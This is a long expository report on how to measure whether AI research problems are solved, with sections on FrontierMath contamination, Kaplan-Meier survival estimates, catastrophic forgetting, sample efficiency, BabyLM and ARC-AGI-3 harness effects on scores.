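OpenAI funded FrontierMath, so it is reasonable to suspect that answers leaked. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems and their solutions. But an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch had withheld, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Astra's 97.6 percent means it solved 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the corrected set. If OpenAI still had access to only the original 28, at least 13 of the 41 were new to it, and Astra failed at most one of those.

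On that assumption, the problem is close to "solved" in the narrow form the test measures, which is finding a definite answer to a research-level question. A model submits a short program that returns the answer, usually a number or a formula, and does not have to prove it.

Adamczewski and Bloom have since introduced a much harder test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. It consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unresolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra scored 3 percent and the four other models scored zero. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimates that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by then.

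This result doesn't reopen the earlier problem. Proving unresolved conjectures should be a separate entry, with its own starting date and pass mark. If the researcher moved an existing problem to a harder test whenever models passed the old one, the problem could never count as solved. Akhtar and colleagues advise test builders to refresh their benchmarks and add harder examples. This keeps a benchmark useful for ranking new models but loses the record of how long the original problem lasted.

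### Counting problems that are still open

A problem that is still open has lasted at least as long as its present age, but nobody knows how much longer it will last. Statisticians call such a lifetime censored. Suppose researchers solved three problems after 3, 5 and 9 years, and two others are still open at ages 8 and 12. Two of the five are open, or 0.40, but using that figure as the share of problems that last more than nine years treats the eight-year-old problem as if it had already lasted that long. Leaving that problem out gives one in four, or 0.25, but ignores the fact that it has lasted eight years.

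The Kaplan-Meier method, a standard tool in medical research, uses only what is known about each problem. For each age at which somebody solved a problem, it calculates what share of the problems open and under observation just before then stayed open. Multiplying the shares up to a given age gives the estimated chance that a problem stays open beyond that age.

| Age in years | Open and under observation just before | What happened | Share that stayed open | Estimated share still open |
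|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | One solved | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 4 | One solved | 3/4 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 8 | 3 | One leaves observation, still open | 3/3 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 2 | One solved | 1/2 | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |
| 12 | 1 | One leaves observation, still open | 1/1 | 0.30 |

The estimated share of problems still open after nine years is 0.30. The eight-year-old problem counts in full until age 8 and then drops out of the calculation. This amounts to assuming that it has a one-half chance of staying open through its ninth year, the same chance the two older problems had.

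With five problems, the estimate is very rough. Its standard error is about 0.24 by the usual formula, so the true share could be almost anything below 0.8. The method is more useful for combining lists of different ages. For example, the 2021 safety agenda can improve the estimates for the first five years, and the 2024 agenda can improve those for the first two.

Kaplan-Meier estimates are reliable only if problems that drop out of observation are as likely to be solved soon as others of the same age. A withdrawn test can break this condition. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a researcher could have recorded software repair as open until the last trustworthy score and censored it after that. But developers tend to examine a test closely when scores approach its ceiling, so the problems that drop out are probably closer to being solved than the rest. The estimate would then overstate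 how long problems stay open, and more so for the list with more withdrawn tests.

### When the clock starts

A problem's age depends on whether the researcher counts from when somebody first named it, first tested it or first worked on it seriously. If the two longest-running of the five problems had no test until four years after they were named, then counting from the first test, the one solved at nine years would have been solved at five, and the one open at 12 years would have been open for eight. The estimated share of problems still open after five years would fall from 0.60 to 0.40, and there would be no estimate for nine years, because nobody would have observed a problem for that long.

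Measuring a problem's age from when it was first named probably makes safety problems look more persistent. Some of them were first proposed as arguments about future systems, before anyone could test them, whereas a paper on an ordinary machine learning failure usually demonstrates it. Amodei and colleagues found little existing work on side effects or reward hacking in 2016, and a problem remaining unsolved for years is poor evidence that it is hard if hardly anyone was trying to solve it.

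Counting from the first test has the opposite weakness. Researchers may wait to build a test until they think a problem is within reach, and a problem that nobody can test is never counted. The start of serious work is the best date for judging difficulty but the easiest to adjust in hindsight, so it needs a fixed threshold, such as the first year with ten papers on the problem.

The main comparison should still start from the date of the list, since the researcher's sample begins then. She can use the other dates in repeat runs. If she measures age from when a problem was first named, a problem named in 2006 and listed in 2016 should enter the Kaplan-Meier table only at age ten, to avoid immortal time bias.

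### The problem record

All of this requires the same facts about every problem, on both lists.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Year named | The first dated document that describes the failure |
| Label date, if any | The year in which a safety agenda or paper first named it as a safety problem |
| Frozen test | The version, year of first use, number of usable tasks, pass mark and known errors or leaks |
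| First and latest best scores | The score, system and date, and any outside help the system had |
| What remains | The kinds of task that systems still fail, and one of the four outcomes |
| Effort and commercial demand | Papers per year, the first year of serious work, and whether customers would pay for a solution |
| Opponent | Whether somebody chooses inputs in order to make the system fail |
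| Moving target | Whether the standard rises as the system becomes more able |

The form that Akhtar and colleagues used for their 60 benchmarks is a good model for the fields on tests and scores. It includes the best result in the original paper, the current top five scores, any defects found after release, and the sources that reported them. For each benchmark, one person filled in the form and another reviewed it.

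In a study of persistence, whoever assigns the outcome should see the scores, the pass mark and the notes on errors, but not the name of the problem or which list it came from. Otherwise, someone who already believes that safety is unusually hard, or that it isn't, will have that belief in mind when deciding borderline cases.

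## Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989 and have several remedies that work in experiments, but they still disagree about whether it is solved. Much of the disagreement is about whether the problem is only the loss of old skills or the wider one of continual learning, which means getting models to keep learning throughout their use, as people do.

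### How training on one task damages another

A network uses the same weights for every task. When it trains on task B after task A, the training data contains no examples from A, so each weight update depends only on the error on B, even if the update worsens performance on A.

A network with two weights is enough to show this. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs. Task A is to return 2 for the input (1, 1), and task B is to return 3 for (1, 0). Training on A with both weights starting at zero brings them to 1, which gives the right answer. When training switches to B, the second input is 0, so only w₁ affects the answer, and each step raises w₁ by half of the remaining error.

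| Training on B | w₁ | w₂ | Output on B (target 3) | Output on A (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Step 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Step 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Step 3 | 2.75 | 1 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| After many steps | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers. Training on B doesn't reach those weights because B's error is already zero at 3 and 1.

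In this network, one step on B changes the output on A by

step size × error on B × (x_A · x_B).

The last term is the two inputs multiplied position by position and summed. Here it is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, so the first step changes A's output by 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. If B's input were (1, −1), the two inputs would be orthogonal, meaning the term would be zero, and training on B would not change A's output. The same principle applies in a deep network, where the effect depends on whether training on the two tasks changes the weights in overlapping directions.

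### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network addition facts involving 1, then those involving 2, and found that it had lost the first set. This was a problem for researchers who used networks as models of the mind, because children can learn one thing after another without such loss. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen recounts in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that the finding helped motivate a theory about the hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores new memories quickly. On this theory, the cortex then learns those memories gradually, mixed in with other experiences.

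Replay applies the same idea to machines by mixing old examples into the new training data. If the two-weight network alternates between training on A and B with small steps, its weights settle at 3 and −1. But replay requires keeping the old data, which can be impractical when there is a lot of it and unlawful when it is private.

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty to the error on B:

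total = error on B + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value at the end of training on A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the network's answers on A depend on that weight. The penalty grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and it grows faster for weights that matter more to A. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

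In the two-weight network, both weights matter equally to A, so each F is 1. With λ = 1 and B's error defined as half the squared difference from the target, the total is lowest at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The network then returns 3 on A and 2 on B, so it is wrong by 1 on each. The penalty has halved the damage to A but left B half learned. The method misses the perfect solution because it penalizes each weight's change separately, even though raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount would not affect A. In their survey *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Huawei, say that such methods depend on how accurately they estimate each weight's importance.

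A very large λ would protect A completely and stop the network from learning B. Even without a penalty, earlier training can make later tasks harder for a network to learn, a problem known as loss of plasticity. According to Lampinen, common techniques such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, reduce it substantially, and some researchers think it arises only because experiments switch tasks abruptly. Jiang and colleagues still count loss of plasticity among the three main long-term difficulties for companies that repeatedly update the same model.

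### Whether larger models forget less

Much of the progress on forgetting came from pretraining models on huge and varied datasets before teaching them anything specific, a practice that was not designed as a remedy. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer found that large pretrained networks resisted forgetting significantly better than networks that started from random weights (*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, 2022). They also found that the pretrained networks' representations of different classes became more orthogonal with scale. The two-weight example suggests why this would help, since tasks with orthogonal inputs do not interfere. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports a surprisingly large benefit from width, the number of units in each layer.

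Lampinen also argues from current practice. Developers train a language model in several stages on very different material, from general text to reinforcement learning, and the model would not be usable if each stage erased what it had learned in the one before.

But size alone may explain less of the benefit. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out that Ramasesh and colleagues found a benefit of scale only in pretrained models, and that another reported benefit disappeared with longer training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that with ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples, models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters lost similar amounts of old skill for a given gain in new skill.

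*A Deafening Silence* (2026) measured forgetting in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. Forgetting fell from 3.1 nats (a unit of prediction error) in a model with 160 million parameters to 0.10 in one with 12 billion. A rise of 3.1 nats typically cuts the probability the model gives to the correct next word to about 1/22 of what it was, while a rise of 0.10 cuts it by only about a tenth. However, the largest models had also trained on the least new text for their size. With more new text, forgetting in large models proved to be "deferred rather than absent". A fair test of scale therefore has to increase the amount of new text along with the size of the model.

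A model's limited capacity is one reason to expect this. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per parameter. They pretrained two small models of the same size, one on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then trained both on Spanish with a penalty against forgetting. The first improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second was nearly full and could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. The two-weight network would face the same limit if its third task were to return 5 for the input (0, 1), because no pair of weights satisfies all three tasks. Some commercial models could face it too, since developers train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.

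Some networks that appear to have forgotten a task may still retain the knowledge. Lampinen describes experiments in which the inner layers of a network kept most of the information about an old task, so retraining the output layers largely restored performance. *A Deafening Silence* likewise locates forgetting in the output weights for words that never occur in the new data. A change to the training algorithm that added no overhead removed between 39 and 68 percent of the forgetting in seven models, and the models still learned the new material.

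### Replay without stored data

A language model can produce its own replay data, because it can generate text resembling what it learned from. Marek and colleagues first tried this on a model with 2 million parameters, which learned in turn to add numbers, reverse their digits, sort their digits and add numbers modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, each new task destroyed its accuracy on the earlier ones. In another run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and had the copy generate examples of the old tasks. Training on these along with examples of the new task eliminated the forgetting.

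They then taught Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, to a billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. This time they penalised any change in the model's predictions on text that it had generated itself. The model learned Verilog, and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell. Replaying another model's training data worked just as well under this penalty. When the model was instead trained to predict that data, it forgot more than with no replay. Most of the paper's experiments use models of at most 46 million parameters and a single new task, so they don't show what happens after many updates to a large model.

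*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the model as its own teacher. The teacher is a copy of the model that is given a question and an expert's answer. The student is given only the question and writes its own response, and training moves its probabilities for each word towards the teacher's. Because the teacher is nearly the same model, matching it requires smaller changes than matching the expert's wording would. The table gives the results, in percent, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 after training on chemistry questions.

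| | New chemistry questions | Average on six older tests | Instruction following, one of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 65.5 | 74.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 35.3 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 66.8 |

A model trained in turn on chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning kept each skill while learning the next when it was trained with self-distillation. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped once training moved on. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt; a version with 3 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues acknowledge that some loss of earlier abilities remains.

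### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Like the student in self-distillation, a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own responses. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers from elsewhere. They trained models on one kind of task and measured the average change in performance on other tasks, including two safety tests. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in percentage points.

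| Task trained on | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means a slight improvement. To find the cause, Chen and colleagues removed features of the reinforcement learning method one at a time. Forgetting mostly stayed low when they removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and when they used a simpler algorithm. It stayed low because the model trained on responses from its current version. Supervised fine-tuning on responses that the model wrote at the start of each pass through the data caused little or no forgetting, but fine-tuning on responses from the original model did not prevent it as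 well.

*RL's Razor* argues that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it keeps the model closer to the original. Reinforcement learning makes some of the answers a model already gives more likely, so it tends to find a nearby solution, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards any answers at all. The paper measures distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same outputs. The divergence on the new task alone accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71 percent in language models. In the image experiment, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also worked out which set of correct labels required the smallest shift, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues report that the link between distance and forgetting does not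 always hold in their experiments, but both papers attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own output.

Pretraining can also make a model less prone to forgetting. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests a pretraining method that searches for weights where small changes do little harm. Among models that learned computer code equally well, those pretrained this way forgot 80 percent less. The method also improved the results of elastic weight consolidation. The models had at most 150 million parameters.

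### Losing old skills and learning throughout use

Lampinen concludes that scale, pretraining and fairly standard precautions have greatly reduced interference without eliminating it. He sees the remaining problem as cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns another one faster and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any person, yet they don't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as that experience would suggest.

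*TFGN* (Ganguli, 2026) calls even the narrow problem unsolved for large language models that must learn several kinds of text without stored data or labels that identify the task. The evidence includes a network with 8 billion parameters that was trained on prose and then on Python code, and that continued the start of a sentence about the history of artificial intelligence with code. But that network started from random weights, so it lacked the protection that comes with pretraining. In Ganguli's experiments on a smaller network, ordinary training caused less than half as much forgetting after pretraining as from a random start (0.54 against 1.17 on the paper's scale). Ganguli also claims to have nearly eliminated forgetting with a new network design, but withholds how the design works, so other researchers cannot check the claim from the paper.

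Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicting that the wider problem, continual learning, would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data, work out what problem it was solving, and add what it learned without overwriting old memories. Nobody had demonstrated this. Liu's standard covers much more than Lampinen's claim about interference, so Liu and Lampinen could both be right.

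### Notes, retrieval and long inputs

Products avoid much of the problem by giving the model new information without changing its weights, so the information can't overwrite an old skill. A chat assistant can save notes about a user in a separate database and read them in a later conversation. With retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. If the material is short enough, a user can put all of it in the input.

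Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues compared retrieval with training on about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. The articles were new to the model. Given the right article, the model answered 91 percent of the questions with every detail correct. Without the article, it reached 89 percent after self-distillation and 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The retrieval figure assumes that the search always finds the right article, which real searches don't do.

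Notes and documents also share limited space in the input. Ganguli argues that the archives of large companies will not fit in any planned model's input, and models can be less reliable over long inputs than short ones. Lampinen thinks it may be enough for a system to write notes, retrieve them when useful and eventually train on them, but he also considers it possible that something more fundamental is missing.

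Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but won't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. LoRA also doesn't guarantee that the model will retain what it learned before. When Marek and colleagues taught mathematics to a model with 205 million parameters, the model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.

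### The problem record

No single test of forgetting has been used unchanged from 1989 to the present, so any score needs a substitute. One option is to require a model to keep 95 percent of its earlier score on each of a fixed set of tests. After the chemistry training, self-distillation kept 98 percent of the six-test average, which would pass if the threshold applied to the average. On instruction following alone, it kept 90 percent, compared with 48 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. That fails, though it closes about nine-tenths of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the pass mark. The individual test is the better guide because an average can hide the loss of a whole skill. The narrow problem therefore counts as much reduced, but only provisionally, since this result comes from one model and one sequence of training.

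| Field | Narrow: losing old skills | Wide: learning throughout use |
|---|---|---|
| Year named | 1989 | 1994 at the latest, when Mark Ring wrote a dissertation on continual learning |
| Label date | January 2026 at the latest, for the loss of safety training | None as a failure; the 2024 agenda lists lifelong learning as a risk |
| Frozen test | None since 1989; substitute: share of earlier scores kept, pass mark 95 percent on each test | None agreed |
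| First and latest best scores | 48 percent kept with ordinary fine-tuning and 90 percent with self-distillation, both from 2026 | No comparable scores |
| What remains | Losses on individual skills, models near capacity, long series of updates | Building on earlier learning, choosing what to learn |
| Outcome | Much reduced (provisional) | Still open, with partial workarounds |
| Effort and commercial demand | Decades of research; companies want to update models without retraining them from the start | Strong demand and growing interest |
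| Opponent | No | Not by definition, though users could deliberately teach a model bad behaviour |
| Moving target | No; an abler model has more to lose, but the share it must keep is fixed | No, if the standard is a human learner |

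## Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency concerns how much data a system needs to reach a given level of performance. What counts as data depends on the setting. In pretraining, the data are the words used to adjust the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, they are the actions the model tries. When a user puts worked examples in a prompt, the data are those examples, and the weights don't change. A model can need a lot of data in one of these settings and little in another.

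Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, measured efficiency in pretraining. They trained eight models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. They then tested whether each model could pick out the correct fact from several options, and fitted the results with

chance of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 ÷ (1 + x)^α

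Here x is the number of sentences, and a higher α means a more efficient model. Two Llama-style models with 208 million and 360 million parameters had α values of 0.103 and 0.120. By this formula, the smaller model needs about 240 sentences for an even chance of getting a fact right, and the larger one about 110. A person can often learn such a fact from one mention. Across all eight models, accuracy was 26 to 33 percent on facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times and 79 to 89 percent on more common ones, and size helped mainly with the rare facts.

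### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children have mastered their native language by the age of 13. By then they have heard fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross et al., 2024). Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo et al., 2025). At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or roughly 270,000 times the 100-million-word limit for a child.

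One objection is that a network starts from random weights, whereas evolution has shaped a child's brain over hundreds of millions of years. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which can hold at most about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to store anything like 27 trillion words, but it could still encode a very good way of learning. Evolution may therefore explain why children need so few words, but networks still need far more.

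Children also see, touch and act on the things people talk about, which a word count does not measure. Mueller and colleagues note that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although studies have linked sight to faster learning. Sight is therefore not essential, but blind children still have other senses and people who respond to them.

The most damaging objection is that the comparison doesn't hold performance fixed. A model trained on trillions of words can answer questions about law, chemistry and programming that no 13-year-old could. A fairer test would train a model on as many words as a child encounters and test it only on skills that a child has.

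### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, comes close to that test. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. GPT-BERT won both tracks in 2024. It is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words in a passage. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Best baseline, 100 million words | GPT-BERT, 10 million | GPT-BERT, 100 million | Reference point |
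|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP: choose the grammatical sentence of two | 69.2 | 81.2 | 86.1 | About 88.6 for people |
| EWoK: judge which statement fits basic world knowledge | 51.9 | 54.6 | 58.4 | 50 for guessing |

Trained on about as many words as a child encounters, the best model scored within 2.5 points of people on grammar but not far above chance on EWoK, a test of world knowledge. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the training text may not contain the knowledge EWoK tests, or that existing network designs learn grammar more easily than facts about objects and concepts. In either case, the shortage of words seems to matter much less for grammar than one would expect from the raw ratio.

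GPT-BERT had an advantage over children, however, because the 2024 rules let entrants repeat the text as often as they liked, and entries that used more computation tended to score higher. In 2025 the organisers capped total reading, including repeats, at ten times the word budget. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the best Strict entry then averaged 36.6, compared with 43.5 for the best version of GPT-BERT retrained under the cap. In Strict-Small, the best entries reached 42.3, compared with 37.4 for the best GPT-BERT version. Adding pictures has not helped so far, since no entry in the track for text and images beat the organisers' own models in either year.

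The 2026 results are not final. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry developed largely by an automated research system. The entry led the public Strict-Small leaderboard on 8 September with an average of 42.25. This is not comparable to the best 2025 average, though the two numbers are almost identical, because the weighting changed. The 2025 average gave equal weight to language tasks and resemblance to human behaviour, while in 2026 language tasks supply seven of the nine equally weighted scores. On everyday physical reasoning, the ten leading entries compared in the paper scored between 36.1 and 40.7, where guessing would give 37.5.

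### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

AI companies have their own reason to care about sample efficiency, because the computation spent on pretraining is estimated to grow fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by only 3 percent. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites these estimates and studies how good a model trained on 200 million tokens could get with unlimited computation.

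The obvious approach is to train a model on the same text repeatedly. *q0* (2026) summarises earlier work by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that repeated text is nearly as valuable as new text for up to about four passes, after which its value declines. Kim and colleagues found that adding passes or parameters eventually made predictions on new text worse because the models overfit, learning the particular examples instead of patterns that hold elsewhere.

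Regularization is the general name for methods that discourage overfitting. One of them is weight decay, the technique that keeps weights small. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, larger models kept improving, and their prediction error (loss) followed

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 ÷ N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Even an infinitely large model would therefore stay at 3.43. Kim and colleagues got below that limit with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions they averaged. Three models of 300 million parameters were enough. For an unlimited number of such models, the estimated loss was 3.34, or 3.27 after further tuning. Separately trained models may pick up different clues in the same text, so their average draws on more of it.

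Combining ensembles with larger models gave an estimated 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency, meaning the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text for the same result. This figure compares limits projected from smaller experiments, not trained models. In a more direct test, Kim and colleagues trained models further on mathematical text. An ensemble using 4 billion tokens beat the usual method using 73 billion, which they report as a 17.5-fold gain. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but they trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 percent of the benefit. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) claims a tenfold gain from an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens.

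Diffusion language models seemed to offer another way to improve sample efficiency. A standard model predicts each word from the words before it, while a diffusion model learns to fill in words hidden at random throughout a passage. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models overtake standard ones when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. To find out why, Gao and colleagues trained models of about 600 million parameters for 120 passes over the same 3 billion tokens.

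| Training method | Average on six tests, percent |
|---|---|
| Standard | 46.83 |
| Standard, with input words hidden at random | 47.98 |
| Diffusion | 48.08 |
| Standard, with five times the usual weight decay | 49.95 |
| Standard, with dropout | 51.30 |

Hiding words from a standard model gave almost all of diffusion's advantage. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, gave a much larger gain, so the benefit seems to come from making the text harder to memorise. *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (Fraij and Dauncey, 2025) used only 302,000 tokens of Shakespeare and found that the standard model predicted new passages better, at 6.58 bits per token compared with at most 7.08 for diffusion. Later work has mostly kept standard models and added noise like that used in diffusion training. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained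 Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests which kinds of noise help, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports gains from a new form of regularization.

A tenfold gain closes one of the five or more orders of magnitude between the number of words a child learns from and the number Qwen3 does. Even if the gain carried over to full scale, which nobody has shown, Qwen3 would still need 27,000 times as many words as the child. Developers got capable models mainly by collecting more text, which avoided the problem of sample efficiency.

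### Trial and error in Atari games

In reinforcement learning, the gap once looked just as bad. DeepMind's 2015 agent practised each Atari game for 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours of play. In 2019 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues proposed a much stricter limit, now known as Atari 100k, which gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play in each.

Two years later, EfficientZero, by Weirui Ye and colleagues, scored just above the human reference on the median game, using one five-hundredth of the 2015 agent's data. It could still have scored below the reference on nearly half of the games. EfficientZero learns to predict how a game will develop and plans with those predictions, so it gets more out of each action.

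Each Atari agent started with random weights and learned one game by updating them. A large language model can use what it learned in pretraining to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from its input, so trial and error becomes a form of learning from a prompt.

### Learning from a few examples in the prompt

Models need a lot of training data before they can learn from a prompt. The BabyLM organisers considered replacing the tests that need further training with prompts that contain no worked examples. But Charpentier and colleagues report that the word limits leave models with too little data to develop a robust ability to learn from a prompt. They cite earlier research in which induction heads, the parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the input and copy what followed it, developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. In 2020, OpenAI's paper on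 GPT-3 showed that larger models also gained more from examples in a prompt. Current models can learn Marcus's "schmister" from a single sentence only because they were trained on trillions of words.

Larger models and more text were not enough for every task of this kind. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, builds tests of general intelligence. In its earlier puzzles, a solver infers a rule from a handful of coloured grids. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that pretrained models still do poorly on the first set, from 2019, if they answer without working through the problem. It credits the breakthrough to models that reason at length before answering.

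The foundation also suspects that recent models have trained on many similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours although nobody had told it what the numbers meant. If a developer generates millions of related puzzles for training, a model may seem to learn from three examples when it has trained on many more.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Players receive no instructions, so they have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The foundation tried every game on ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two of them finished. The score measures how few actions a player needs. For each completed level it is

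level score = [min(1.15, human actions ÷ AI actions)]²

If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25 percent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels carry more weight, and reasoning between moves isn't counted. At release, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50 percent.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on the same set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores come from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a game and determine what information it keeps between turns. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

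| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's weights were the same in both cases. With the Standard harness, it probably had to rediscover anything it hadn't written down, which takes extra actions or leaves levels unfinished. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions under which humans play. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7 percent.

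A harness can also contain hints about the games. In the foundation's early tests, a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent in one game but left it at 0 in another. The Provider Adapter differs because it consists of general memory features and worked across the whole set.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. In these games, it learned from less experience than people did. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the score doesn't account for what a model learned beforehand. The task is harder for systems that must run offline and finish within nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes one such entry, which scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games.

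### The problem record

People score only about 88.6 percent on BLiMP, so a pass mark of 95 percent would be unreasonable. Setting the mark at 95 percent of the human score gives 84.2, which GPT-BERT passed in 2024. On EWoK, where the usual mark of 95 applies, GPT-BERT closed only 15 percent of the gap between the best baseline and the mark, so pretraining on the number of words a child encounters remains an open problem. In practice, developers work around it by training on trillions of extra words, which the BabyLM rules exclude as outside help.

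Learning from a prompt has improved far more. Astra's score of 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 is above the halfway point between 0.5 and 95 percent, which is about 48, so the problem counts as much reduced. Astra's score of 99.9 percent means the problem counts as solved if the preserved reasoning is part of the system.

| Field | Pretraining from text | Reinforcement learning | Learning from the prompt |
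|---|---|---|---|
| Year named | 2018 at the latest (Marcus) | 2016 at the latest (Lake and colleagues) | 2016 at the latest, as learning to learn (Lake and colleagues) |
| Label date | None in the three agendas | 2016, only for learning from few human judgements | None in the three agendas |
| Frozen test | BLiMP and EWoK within 100 million words; BabyLM's rules and averages have changed | Atari 100k, 2019 | ARC-AGI-3, March 2026; hidden games, two harnesses |
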